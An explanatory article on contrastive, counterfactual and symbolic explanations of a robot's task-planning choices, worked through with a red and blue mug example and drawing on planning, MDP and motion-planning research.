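# Counterfactual and symbolic explanations of a robot's choices in task planning

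## The choice to be explained and the kinds of answer

Task planning determines which actions a robot takes, and in what order, to reach a goal. People who work beside such a robot, or who are accountable for what it did, sometimes want to know why it handled one object and not another. Research on how to answer them is part of explainable AI. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) traces much of that field's identity to a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and notes that many of the field's early methods dealt with systems that make a single decision, such as neural networks that classify inputs. A robot's choice of object differs from a classification because it is one step in a sequence. The reason for grasping a mug is often what the robot can do once it holds the mug, which an explanation of the grasp alone would leave out.

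### A red mug and a blue mug

Suppose a robot with one arm and one gripper must put either of two mugs in the sink. The red mug stands free on the table, while a box blocks the blue one. Every action costs 1. The robot takes the red mug.

A task planner is a program that finds a sequence of actions leading from the current state to a goal. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) defines a planning problem as a tuple P = ⟨F, A, I, G⟩. F is a set of facts that can each be true or false, A is the set of actions, I is the initial state, which gives every fact a truth value, and G is the goal, a formula over the facts. For the mugs, G is "the red mug is in the sink or the blue mug is in the sink". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. All other facts keep their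 values. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end.

*COAST* (2024), which presents a planner for robot arms, writes "pick" with the preconditions that the hand is empty and the object lies in the named place. The mugs need one more, that nothing stands in the way, and *Receding Horizon Task and Motion Planning in Changing Environments* (2020) has it: there the manipulator can pick up an object only if it holds nothing else and no other object obstructs the target. Put together, with an effect that stops a lifted object from being an obstacle, the action looks like this:

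```
pick(o, p)        take object o from place p
  preconditions   handempty
                  on(o, p)
                  there is no object x with blocks(x, o)
  effects         holding(o) becomes true
                  handempty and on(o, p) become false
                  blocks(o, y) becomes false for every object y
```

The companion action place(o, p) requires holding(o). It makes on(o, p) and handempty true and holding(o) false.

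At the start the robot can carry out pick(red, table), because the gripper is empty, the mug is on the table and nothing blocks it. It cannot carry out pick(blue, table), because blocks(box, blue) is true. Two plans reach the goal without wasted steps:

- Red plan: pick(red, table), place(red, sink). Cost 2.
- Blue plan: pick(box, table), place(box, side), pick(blue, table), place(blue, sink). Cost 4.

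In the blue plan, lifting the box unblocks the blue mug, and the robot then puts the box down because its gripper must be empty before the next pick. Planning researchers call this kind of connection, where one action creates a condition required for a later one, a causal link. Baier and colleagues describe these links as a widely used way of justifying what a single action contributes to a plan.

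Planners for real robot arms attach more conditions to "pick". In *ScheduleStream* (2025), which plans for robots with several arms, the action also requires a valid kinematic solution, meaning roughly that the arm can get into a position from which the grasp works. *Prime the search* (2025) gives its planner a named relation for when one object hinders picking another. A fact such as blocks(box, blue) therefore summarizes a good deal of geometry, and an explanation that starts from it is only as reliable as the part of the system that set it to true.

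### How the robot could have arrived at the red mug

Suppose first that the robot runs a symbolic planner that looks for the lowest-cost plan. The planner tries sequences of actions, finds the red plan at cost 2, and stops once it has ruled out any plan with a lower cost. It need not complete the blue plan, because moving the box already brings that plan's cost to 2. The facts, preconditions, effects and costs remain available afterwards, so anyone can rerun the planner with the blue mug as the target. Some planners, though, accept any valid plan. Gigante and colleagues note that a planner may pick from the available plans non-deterministically. In that case, the red plan would still have a lower cost, but this would have played no part in the choice.

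A behaviour tree, by contrast, controls the robot through a tree of conditions and actions run in a fixed order. In *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017), a sequence node runs its children in order until one fails, while a fallback node runs its children in order until one succeeds. A designer might put a fallback at the top, with a branch for the red mug first and a branch for the blue mug second. The red branch is a sequence: check that the red mug is free, pick it, place it. The check succeeds, the robot picks the red mug, and the blue branch never runs. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes condition nodes as returning success or failure, never "still running". A log of the run therefore holds a definite result for each condition the tree reached. It holds no costs, because the tree compared none. The designer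 may have put the red branch first to save effort, but that would be the designer's reason and would not appear anywhere in the run.

The robot might also run a learned policy, a rule that maps the current situation to an action. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, write it as π: s → a. If the policy is a neural network, it takes in a camera image and outputs a movement; a vision-language-action model (VLA) also takes in an instruction. Such a network may have learned from its training that blocked objects make poor targets, or it may equally have learned that red things go in sinks. Either habit would lead the robot to choose the red mug here, and nothing inside the network is labelled to show which one it learned. Marfil and colleagues hold that the reasons behind behaviour of this sort "are not accessible", which seems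 too strong, since a researcher can still change the scene and watch the choice, or measure which parts of the image influence the output. However, Baier and colleagues point out that such measurements may show which features influenced an action without showing how the action serves the longer-term objective. Some policies also produce text about the scene and the plan before they move, called an embodied chain of thought. This text looks like an explanation, but it may not have influenced the movement.

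### Three answers to one question

The question "Why the red mug and not the blue one?" contains a fact and a foil. The fact is the robot's choice, the red mug, and the foil is the alternative the questioner has in mind, the blue mug. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) also requires that the fact and foil concern the same variable or set of variables, and that they cannot both be true. Which answer is useful depends on the foil. Someone who asks "Why the red mug and not the red plate?" wants to hear that the goal requires a mug, and an explanation about the box would not help.

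A contrastive explanation is an answer to "why the fact rather than the foil?". In planning it usually sets two plans side by side:

> The job takes two actions with the red mug but would take four with the blue mug, because the robot would first have to move the box out of the way.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) uses this form of answer, which contains a specific plan in which the foil occurs. It also describes an alternative by Eifler and colleagues, who answer with properties that would hold if the foil were part of the plan. For the mugs, such an answer might be "any plan that takes the blue mug has to move the box".

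A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the robot to choose the foil. The obvious candidate is "had the box not been there, the robot would have taken the blue mug", and it is wrong, or at least unsupported. Without the box the blue plan costs 2, the same as the red plan, and the outcome depends on how the planner breaks ties. A counterfactual is valid only if the proposed change does produce the foil when the model or policy runs again. This one passes, provided the planner takes the cheapest plan:

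> Had the box been blocking the red mug instead of the blue one, the robot would have taken the blue mug.

Now the red plan costs 4 and the blue plan costs 2. Raising the cost of picking the red mug above 3 would also change the robot's choice, because the red plan would then cost more than 4. Marfil and colleagues cite a further requirement for robots, that the changed state and the changed action both be physically possible. Moving a box in front of another mug easily meets this requirement.

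A symbolic explanation is one in named objects, relations, preconditions, costs or goals, as opposed to pixels or network activations:

> blocks(box, blue) was true, so pick(blue, table) was not applicable. All preconditions of pick(red, table) were true.

Each statement in the answer is correct, but the answer is incomplete for a planner that could have moved the box. Completing it requires adding the costs, which turns it into the contrastive answer in another notation.

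The three labels can all apply to the same answer. "Contrastive" describes the question that the answer fits, "counterfactual" describes its content (a changed condition and the outcome that follows), and "symbolic" describes its vocabulary. For example, replacing blocks(box, blue) with blocks(box, red) in the initial state gives a counterfactual, in symbols, that answers a contrastive question. Gigante and colleagues do the same for a delivery problem that has no solution because the driver starts away from the truck. Their counterfactual changes at(driver, coffee-shop) to at(driver, depot), and a plan then exists.

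The literature accordingly uses "contrastive" and "counterfactual" loosely. Gigante and colleagues treat contrastive explanations, which compare a plan with one that the user suggests, as a separate line of work from counterfactual ones. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) combines the two, so that a contrastive explanation can be a changed input i′ that, together with a knowledge base, entails the other outcome o′. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* builds the overlap into its format, which pairs a set of reasons with a set of counterfactuals so that at least one counterfactual contradicts each reason. In its example from social robotics, a robot ended a task instead of repeating a sequence for the user. The reason is a frustration level of 0.8, and the counterfactual is that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below. In the same format,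 the mug answer has "the box blocks the blue mug" as its reason and "if the box blocks the red mug, the target is the blue mug" as its counterfactual.

### Miller's account of contrastive questions

Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, gave questions of this form a mathematical treatment. He works with structural causal models. Such a model has a set of variables and, for each variable that the model accounts for, an equation that computes its value from the others. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overrides its equation, and lets the rest of the model follow. A model of the mug choice needs four lines:

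```
Blocked   =  the mug that the box blocks: red, blue or neither
CostRed   =  4 if Blocked = red,  otherwise 2
CostBlue  =  4 if Blocked = blue, otherwise 2
Target    =  blue if CostBlue < CostRed, otherwise red
```

(The last line settles ties in favour of red, which is an arbitrary choice.)

Miller defines a contrastive cause as a pair of values, one that a variable actually had and one that it did not. McAreavey and Liu (2023) restate the conditions in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*. The actual value must be at least part of a cause of the fact. The foil must be false. Under some intervention on the model, the other value must be at least part of a cause of the foil. The two values must differ, and the pair should leave out nothing that meets these conditions. "Cause" here has a technical sense based on a but-for test, which requires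 that the event would not have happened without this value, if necessary with some other variables held at their actual values.

For the mugs, the pair is ⟨Blocked = blue, Blocked = red⟩. If Blocked were red, CostRed would rise to 4, CostBlue would fall to 2, and Target would switch to blue. A good answer includes both what was the case and what would have brought about the foil, and the pair contains both. The two values must differ, which the philosopher Peter Lipton called the difference condition. This excludes the empty gripper, which is a precondition of pick(red, table), as a free mug is, but would have been present in either case.

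Miller treats an explanation as more than a cause because it depends on who is asking. His definition includes the set of situations that the questioner thinks possible, and a pair can explain the choice only if the questioner was unsure about that pair beforehand. Somebody who follows the robot through a log, with no view of the table, learns something from "the box was blocking the blue mug", but a person standing at the table has already seen the box and needs a different explanation, perhaps that moving it would have doubled the number of actions.

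Miller also distinguishes two kinds of question. In "why the red mug rather than the blue one?" the foil never happened, and McAreavey and Liu call this variant counterfactual. In "why the red mug today, but the blue one yesterday?" both events took place, and the question is called bi-factual. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses the same terms and gives the patterns as "why P rather than Q?" and "why P but Q?". For a bi-factual question, one can compare the logs of two real runs. A counterfactual question has no second run, so somebody has to compute or stage one, and the answer then depends on whether the model or the staging is right.

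McAreavey and Liu show that Miller's definition inherits a problem from the older definition it builds on, Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation. In one of their examples, either lightning or a dropped match would be enough to start a forest fire. If the questioner has no prior view about which of these occurred, or whether there was a fire at all, the older definition yields no explanation, though "lightning" and "a match" are both sensible ones. This is because it requires the fire to be certain in every situation that the questioner considers possible. The problem does not affect the form of the question, and the two replacements that McAreavey and Liu propose, which are built on later definitions, both keep the pairing of fact and foil. It seems safest to use Miller's form for the question and its answer, but to be more careful with his exact test for which answers count.

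### Faithful and plausible answers

Any of these answers may still fail to describe how the robot made its choice. A faithful explanation reports what determined the choice, while a plausible explanation convinces the reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) made this distinction for language software, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an interpretation can convince people even when it is unfaithful and even when the model's answer is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that faithfulness is hard to assess because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers have to measure it through proxies, and different proxies can lead to different conclusions.

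An explanation of the robot's choice of mug can be plausible without being faithful. The robot might run a learned policy that chooses by colour, because the mug that went into the sink was red in nearly all of its training examples. A second network, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces a sentence after each action, such as "I took the red mug because the box was blocking the blue one." Anyone looking at the table will accept that, since the box is in the way and a person would probably have given the same reason. But the policy would have taken the red mug even if the box had been in front of it, or if there had been no box. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* uses this arrangement, a separate text generator that learns from human explanations, as its example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness.

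Whether the sentence is faithful depends on how the robot made its choice. The same words would be faithful, as far as they go, if they came from the planner that looks for the lowest-cost plan, because the box raised the cost of the blue plan from 2 to 4. They would be unfaithful again if they came from the behaviour tree, because it took the red branch without checking on the blue mug.

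## Comparing the robot's plan with the alternative the user expected

A user who asks "why the red mug and not the blue one?" has probably not worked out a plan for the blue mug, so the system has to produce one before it can compare the two. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, by Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, gives a detailed method for doing this with task planners. The method turns the user's question into a constraint, adds it to the original problem, and has the same planner solve the problem again.

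### From a question to a second plan

Take a planning model Π and a constraint φ that the robot's plan does not satisfy, such as "the blue mug goes in the sink". The restricted model Π × φ is a model whose every plan is also a plan for Π and satisfies φ. A restriction can therefore take plans away but never add any. From there the method runs as follows:

1. The user picks a question type and fills in the action.
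2. The software derives φ and writes Π × φ in the planner's own input language. Planning researchers call this step compilation.
3. The planner solves the restricted model.
4. A separate program checks the new plan against the original model.
5. The interface shows both plans and their costs, and marks the actions that are new, missing or at a different time.

The user can then add another constraint or go back and try a different one. The question types come from a study in which people asked 168 questions about plans, 75 of them of the form "why is this action in the plan?". Seven types are contrastive, and each yields its own constraint:

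| Question | Constraint | How it enters the model |
|---|---|---|
| Why is action A not in the plan? | A must occur | A makes a new fact true, and the goal requires that fact |
| Why is A in the plan? | A must not occur | A new fact is true at the start, A makes it false, and the goal requires it |
| Why A in this state and not B? | B takes A's place | The planner keeps the plan up to that state, applies B, and plans again from the result |
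| Why A before B and not after? | A may occur only after B | B makes a new fact true, and A requires it |
| Why is A outside time window W? | A may occur only within W | A requires a new fact that is true only during W |
| Why is A not within W? | A must occur within W and may also occur at other times | The goal requires a second version of A that can run only during W |
| Why A at time T and not at least d earlier (or later)? | A must occur, and only at least d earlier (or later) | The goal requires A, and A requires a fact that is true only in that period |

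For the mugs, the missing action is place(blue, sink), so the question belongs to the first type. The compilation gives the place action one more effect and the goal one more condition:

```
place(o, p)       as before, with one more effect:
                  done_place(o, p) becomes true
goal              (on(red, sink) or on(blue, sink))
                  and done_place(blue, sink)
```

The fact done_place(blue, sink) is false at the start, and only putting the blue mug in the sink can make it true, so every plan for the new model contains that action. The robot cannot begin with pick(blue, table) because the box is still in the way. The lowest-cost plan is the blue plan. Compared with the robot's original plan, it removes two actions, adds four, and raises the cost from 2 to 4. This gives the same contrastive answer as before for the mugs, that the robot would need four actions instead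 of two because it would first have to move the box.

The part about the box goes a little beyond what the software displays. The interface shows the plans and their costs, but the reader has to notice that lifting the box makes pick(blue, table) possible. A program could find this in the causal link between the two actions, but that would be an extra step.

The comparison depends heavily on which constraint the software derives. The third type does not work here, although it seems closer to the question ("why pick the red mug in this state and not the blue one?"), because pick(blue, table) is not applicable at the start and so there is no resulting state to plan from. If the constraint instead requires pick(blue, table) somewhere in the plan, a planner that accepts any valid plan could put the red mug in the sink, move the box, and then pick up the blue mug for no purpose. This plan has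 a cost of 5 and satisfies the constraint, but it does not show what choosing the blue mug as the target would involve.

Krarup and colleagues have the same difficulty in their main example, a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, deliver two pallets. A robot must set up a shelf before either can unload there. The first answer to why Tom does not set up shelf 4 is a plan in which he sets it up and neither robot uses it. They therefore propose a stricter compilation, which marks every fact that depends on the forced action and requires one of the marked facts to be part of the goal. Tom then uses shelf 4, but only to put a pallet down and pick it up again, and the plan grows from 23.004 to 29.003 minutes. They acknowledge that this is still not a real use of the shelf, since the plan would still be valid without the whole detour.

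The comparison is more helpful when the user asks about an action that seems unnecessary. In the original warehouse plan, which takes 20.003 minutes, Tom sets up both shelves that the job needs and then drives from shelf 1 to shelf 2 for no apparent reason. If the user forbids the drive, the new plan takes 23.502 minutes. Tom stays at shelf 1, so Jerry cannot get in to deliver the second pallet, and Tom has to fetch and deliver it instead. The drive cleared the way for Jerry, which is hard to see from the original plan alone.

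The method requires the user and the planner to share a vocabulary. The question "Why not the clean mug?" cannot be translated into a constraint if the model contains no fact about cleanliness. Users can still address some questions outside the vocabulary by adding several constraints in a row. For instance, a user who thinks a pallet spends too long in transit cannot constrain that duration directly, but can push loading and unloading closer together, one question at a time.

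To test speed, Krarup and colleagues took twelve planning-competition problems about space-station crews, crates and elevators, and generated ten random questions of each type for each problem, 840 in all. The median increase in planning time was below 4 seconds on every problem, but one question added 117.4 seconds and another cut planning time by 245.02 seconds because its constraint made the search easier. In a second test, they added up to twelve constraints to each of 30 problems, and the planner still found a plan within five minutes for 20 of them at the end. None of these problems involved a robot arm, so the results show that the compilation adds little work for the planner, but not how long an answer takes when each action also needs a feasible movement.

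### When the alternative is impossible, worse or better

Sometimes the restricted problem has no plan. In the warehouse, a user might ask why Tom sets up shelf 6 instead of loading the second pallet, which is nearby. If Tom loaded it then, both robots would be holding pallets with no shelf ready, and they could not finish the job because a robot holding a pallet cannot set up a shelf. This applies only to loading the pallet at that moment. If the user asks why Tom never loads it, the planner finds a 23.502-minute plan in which Tom loads it later. An answer that an alternative is impossible should therefore include the exact constraint that made it so.

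The explanation should also make clear whether the alternative has been proved impossible. For 86 of the 840 random questions, the planner found no plan within its time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. Krarup and colleagues had already replaced questions that provably had no solution, so it is unknown whether these 86 have one. Questions that forbid an action failed most often, 30 times out of 120, perhaps because the goal depends on some of the forbidden actions. The mug problem is small enough to check exhaustively. If the box were too heavy to lift, a planner could check every reachable state, find that pick(blue, table) is applicable in none of them, and report that no plan uses the blue mug. On larger problems, the planner can often report only that it found no plan in three minutes, which does not prove that none exists. Krarup and colleagues do not attempt to explain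 why a restricted problem has no solution.

*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does give causes when it explains the plans of robot teams in a simulated search-and-rescue setting. A plan specifies which robot does which task (task allocation), in what order and when (scheduling), and along which path (motion planning). The user proposes only a different allocation, for example a dump truck in place of an ambulance, and the planner derives the schedule and paths. The proposal is infeasible if a robot lacks a trait that its task requires, if a task would have to start before another that it depends on, or if there is no valid path, and the explanation includes which of these applies. Similarly, in the mug example, the gripper might be too narrow for the blue mug, the proposed order might have the robot pick up the mug before it has moved the box, or the arm might have no way round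 the box.

If the proposal is feasible but worse, the system compares the two solutions by total time, time per task and time per robot. It keeps the differences above 10%, a threshold the authors set by experiment, and inserts them into sentence templates. In one example, the dump truck replaces the ambulance at a pile of debris, and the total time rises from 45.55 to 63.4 minutes. The increase appears in the explanation as "32% more time", though by ordinary arithmetic it is 39%. The explanation also includes the difference in speed as a likely cause, since the ambulance travels at 40 metres per second and the dump truck at 4.

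An ambulance cannot travel through rubble at 40 metres per second. The correct figure was 8, and the error had been planted to see whether an operator would find it. The comparison accurately described why the planner preferred the ambulance, which revealed that the preference was a mistake. This may be the best argument for including the model's inputs in an answer as well as the two totals. A user who is told "because the box is in front of it" can check that by looking at the table, but has no way to check "The blue mug would take four actions" on its own.

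The foil may also be better than the robot's own plan. Schneider and colleagues exclude this case from their definition because they treat the system's solution as optimal for the problem specification it received. The experiments in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* suggest that this assumption is optimistic for planners in general. On the harder problems, many of the random questions led to better plans than the original, and in one case the improvement was 84.83 on a plan of length 256.171. The constraint had removed part of the search space where the planner was wasting time.

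In that situation, the robot cannot justify its plan as the better one. If a planner that accepts any valid plan had moved the box and taken the blue mug at cost 4, planning for the user's question "why not the red one?" would produce a plan of cost 2. The correct answer would be that the plan with the red mug is better and the planner did not find it. The user still gains the better plan.

### Choices under uncertainty

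Robots sometimes drop what they pick up. If each pick has a one in ten chance of failing and the robot retries until it succeeds, a pick costs 1/0.9, or about 1.11, on average, and the plans for the two mugs cost about 2.11 and 4.22. Planning researchers model such problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of states, actions, the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another state, and a reward or cost for each transition. Its solution is a policy, which specifies an action for each state, so the foil becomes a different action in some state or a different policy.

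One early proposal, *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), simulates the robot's policy and the policy the user has in mind from the same starting state, then describes the states and outcomes that occur on only one of the two paths. In the mug example, this would pick out the box, which the robot moves only on the blue path. But on a long task, the two paths may differ in many ways, most of which will not interest the user.

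Selecting what to mention is the main concern of Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*. Their robot does not manipulate anything. It crosses a map of 25 cells, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The method begins with a number for each action a in each state s:

ω(s, a) = Σ δ(s, a, s′) · ρ(s′), summed over all next states s′

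Here δ(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching s′, and ρ(s′) is the value of being there, in this example the expected distance still to go. In cell 10 the robot can move east or south. The expected distance is 5.555 from the cell to the east, 9.999 from the cell to the south, and 6.666 from cell 10 itself, so:

```
ω(10, east)   =  0.9 × 5.555  +  0.1 × 6.666  =  about 5.67
ω(10, south)  =  0.9 × 9.999  +  0.1 × 6.666  =  about 9.67
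```

A state is critical if the gap between its highest and lowest ω exceeds a threshold. In the example, the threshold is 0 and the gap in cell 10 is 4, so cell 10 is critical, as are four other cells. The explanation covers the critical cells on the robot's route and adds that all other decisions lead to equivalent routes.

The reason given in the explanation depends on two further measures. "Responsibility" is an action's ω minus the lowest ω in that state. It is 0 for east and 4 for south, which means that going south adds about four cells to the journey. "Constrictiveness" is the number of choices still open at critical states further along, which is four after east and two after south. Despite the name, a higher number means a less constrictive action. East is better on both measures, so the robot explains that east gives the shortest and most flexible route.

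The second half of that explanation is doubtful as a reason. The reward function in the example counts only distance, so a policy computed from it would go east whenever that route was shorter, even if no choices remained afterward. Flexibility is a real advantage of going east, and a listener may want to know about it, but it did not determine the move. In the terms used for the mugs, Chen and colleagues combine a faithful reason with a merely plausible one in one sentence. An implementation could avoid this by mentioning only the quantities in the reward function.

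Many robots do weigh several objectives, and then the user may want to know how the robot traded one off against another. This is the subject of *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020), by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan. Simmons (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Better Grounding*, summarizes the method. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features such as time, collisions and intrusiveness, and the planner first finds the best policy for that sum. It then puts an upper bound B on one feature, say time, that the best policy does not meet, and solves the problem again:

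minimize the total expected cost, subject to expected time ≤ B

The result is the best policy among the faster ones. In Simmons's example, a robot driving between two locations chooses a 10-minute route with no expected collisions and no intrusion on people. Under the time bound, it finds a 7-minute route with 0.4 expected collisions and moderate intrusiveness. The robot explains its choice by describing both routes and stating that saving three minutes is not worth the increase in expected collisions and intrusiveness.

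That final judgement has a definite mathematical content, because the planner chose the slower route under a weighted sum:

3 × (weight of a minute) < 0.4 × (weight of a collision) + (weighted increase in intrusiveness)

A listener learns something about how the weights relate to each other, though not the weights themselves, and can object to that relation. For example, someone in a hurry on an empty floor might well want the other route. Unlike the warehouse method, this one doesn't need the user to supply a foil, because the bound generates it. This suits people who don't know what to ask, although the generated alternative may not be the one they were wondering about. In the mug example, the explanation might be that the robot could have kept its arm further from an open laptop by taking the blue mug, but this would have taken two more actions.

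### Alternatives that fail on geometry

So far the comparisons have relied on the planner's symbols. If the preconditions of pick(blue, table) are true, the model allows the action, but a real arm may be too short to reach the mug, or may have no workable grasp or free path to it. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) gives an example in which a robot has to see the coloured side of a block. In one version of the problem, the symbolic model lets the robot look without first picking up the block, and most candidate plans skip the grasp because it adds an action. When the system tries to compute movements for these plans, it finds none that bring the coloured side into view. It therefore assigns the plans an infinite cost, and the search shifts to plans that grasp the block first. If somebody asked this robot why it picks up the block, a symbolic comparison would find a shorter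 plan without the grasp, and the robot's choice would look like a mistake.

A motion planner computes the movement for a single step. *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, by Brandão, Canal and colleagues, describes this as finding a trajectory ξ that minimizes a cost C[ξ] and satisfies a set of constraints H, such as reaching the target, avoiding collisions and staying below a speed limit. The paper considers two questions, "why did you fail?" and "why this trajectory and not that one?", and presents prototypes that answer both for a simulated Toyota robot.

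When planning fails, one prototype tries every subset of the constraints. Three constraints give eight subsets, and each further constraint doubles the number. If the prototype drops the requirement to reach the target, it penalizes distance from the target so that the hand still gets as close as it can. It ranks collision-free results higher if they have a low cost, keep many constraints and end close to the target. In the demonstration, the robot fails to reach a water tap, and the prototype reports that the task would be feasible without the speed constraint and with the tap 0.15 metres from its actual position. This explanation is much more useful than "planning failed", but Brandão, Canal and colleagues found in *How experts explain motion planner output* that several motion-planning experts also wanted to know why the constraints conflict.

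To ask the contrastive question, the user draws the trajectory they expected by setting a few waypoints. Hand-drawn trajectories are often slightly infeasible, and rejecting them for that would not answer the user's question. The prototype therefore searches for the nearest feasible trajectory and asks whether the user meant that one. If it scores worse than the robot's own trajectory on the planner's objective, the prototype gives that as the explanation. If it scores better, the prototype explains that the planner would have needed a starting guess closer to it. In the demonstration, a user asks why the arm does not approach a handle from the front. The drawn trajectory collides with an object behind the robot, so the prototype repairs it and finds that the repaired version scores worse than the robot's own.

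When the user's alternative is better than the robot's plan, a case missing from *CE-MRS*, the explanation here concerns the planner instead of the plan. Brandão and colleagues give another example, in which a planner that keeps improving its solution until time runs out had 10 seconds and sent the robot round one side of a table. When the user asks about the other side, the prototype reruns the planner with a large time limit and stops when the solution comes close to the path the user drew, which takes about 30 seconds. It then reports that a 30-second time limit would have produced the expected path. This explanation is faithful in a way that a comparison of costs is not, because the prototype reran the actual planner and changed only the time limit. However, the work reports four demonstrations in simulation and no success rates, so it is unknown how often such explanations are correct.

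Combined task and motion planning must find a sequence of actions together with a grasp, an arm position and a path for each action. Systems from 2025 and 2026 already record much of what an explanation would need, mostly for debugging or replanning. In *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025), a two-armed robot's motion planner returns a short failure comment, the step at which planning failed, and a template sentence that names the action, the arm, and the collision or unreachable position. For example, it can report that the two arms collided while slicing food. A vision-language model uses this message to revise the plan, but the same sentence would also answer a person who asks why the robot did not use its left arm.

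*Beyond the End-Effector* (2026), which plans contact along the whole arm, shows how finely a log can separate causes. The planner produced a complete plan in 69 of 74 attempts. Of 148 candidate plans 24 failed:

- 11 because the sliding path would cause a collision
- 8 because the arm had no collision-free way to slide from one waypoint to the next
- 4 because the arm could not get into the first position
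- 1 because it violated a safety margin in the constraints

The robot should explain each of these causes differently because the user can fix them in different ways. A user who is told "the arm cannot reach the blue mug" might move the mug closer, while one who is told "the arm would hit the cabinet" might move the cabinet.

Logs of this kind also show that the word "cannot" in an explanation may rest on very little evidence. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) includes a task in which a robot hangs up a tool. Planning refusals make up 45% of the failures on this task, and in three out of five of these refusals the planner rejected every candidate grasp. One logged message reads "0/1 candidate grasps had a feasible CuRobo plan", which means that CuRobo, the motion planner, had tried only one grasp. Explaining this failure as "the robot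 cannot grasp the tool" would be a large overstatement, since a second candidate might have worked.

The opposite error, in which a planner accepts something that the robot cannot do, seems to be at least as common. In *TiPToP* (2026), a system that plans rearrangements from camera images, the developers traced every failure in 173 trials to a component. In only 5 of the 55 failures did the task and motion planner find no plan in time. Another 31 were missed or unstable grasps, and 13 came from wrongly estimated object shapes, which led to collisions during execution. The remaining 6 were errors of the vision-language model that detects objects. A comparison based on this planner could present a foil as feasible when the gripper would have slipped off. It could also present a feasible foil as infeasible, because the system surrounds a curved object such as a banana with a shape that is too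 large, which might lead a planner to reject a good grasp.

An explanation can allow for some of this by including how far the planner searched. Brandão and colleagues point out that a full explanation of failure may require a proof that no solution exists, and planners that work by sampling grasps and paths do not normally supply one. If the blue mug stood against a wall behind its box, a careful answer might be:

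> To use the blue mug, the robot would first have to move the box. Even if it did, the planner tried 24 grasps on the mug in 10 seconds and found none that would keep the gripper clear of the wall.

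## Finding the smallest change that would alter the plan

The comparisons so far kept the robot's problem the same and forced the user's alternative into the plan. But a user who would like the robot to use the blue mug next time, for example, may want to know what would have to change in the problem for the robot to choose it, which the cost of a second plan does not show.

Gigante and colleagues generalize this question. They note that earlier work on counterfactuals in planning looked for small changes to an existing plan, which doesn't help when the problem has no plan. They instead change the problem, and call the changed problem a counterfactual scenario.

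### Permitted changes and properties of plans

The method takes a planning problem P, a property ψ that the user wants plans to have, and a relation C that lists the permitted changes. A pair of problems (P, P′) is in C if a single step may turn P into P′. A path is a sequence of such steps starting from P, and Δ(P′) is the number of steps in the shortest path to P′.

The property ψ is a formula in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), which describes how facts change over a finite sequence of states. A plan satisfies ψ if the states it passes through do, including the initial state. Besides "and", "or" and "not" (¬), the logic has operators for time:

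```
◇ on(blue, sink)                at some point the blue mug is in the sink
□ ¬on(red, sink)                the red mug is never in the sink
○ holding(box)                  in the next state the robot holds the box
¬holding(blue) U holding(box)   the robot will hold the box, and does not
                                hold the blue mug before then
```

Such formulas are easy to get wrong. In a delivery example by Gigante and colleagues, the user wants the truck to visit the coffee shop before the butchery. Their formula requires that whenever the truck is at the coffee shop, it is at the butchery in the next state. But the truck has to stay at the coffee shop for a step to unload the coffee, so no plan that unloads coffee there can satisfy the formula.

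The two kinds of counterfactual scenario differ in how many plans must have the property:

- Existential: the P′ with the lowest Δ(P′) such that at least one valid plan for P′ satisfies ψ.
- Universal: the P′ with the lowest Δ(P′) such that P′ has at least one valid plan and every valid plan for P′ satisfies ψ.

### The blue mug under both definitions

To apply these definitions to the mugs, suppose the model has three objects (the two mugs and the box) and three places (table, side and sink), and only the box can block anything. This gives 15 facts: one for whether the gripper is empty, three for what the robot holds, nine for where the objects are, and two for which mug the box blocks. The property ψ is ◇on(blue, sink). Assume C permits changes only to the initial state, one fact per step, which is the simplest case that Gigante and colleagues study.

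The existential version needs no change to P, because the blue plan is already valid and puts the blue mug in the sink. The definition allows P itself as an answer, but from it the user learns only that the robot could have used the blue mug, not what would have made it do so. The existential version is more useful when no plan has the property. If the robot had no action for lifting the box, a single change, making blocks(box, blue) false, would be an answer. The user would then learn that the robot could have used the blue mug if the box had not been in the way.

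The universal version does need a change, because the red plan is valid and never moves the blue mug. Every plan that uses only the red mug has to go. Of the 15 possible one-fact changes, exactly two achieve this:

- on(red, table) becomes false. The red mug is then nowhere, so the robot can't pick it up, and only the blue mug can meet the goal.
- on(blue, sink) becomes true. The blue mug is then in the sink before the robot does anything, so every plan has the property from the start.

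Making handempty false would also eliminate the red plan, but it would leave no plans, and the definition requires at least one. The second change above is useless as an explanation. A stricter property, ◇on(blue, sink) ∧ □¬on(red, sink), excludes it, because the robot could still add the red mug to the sink and have a valid plan.

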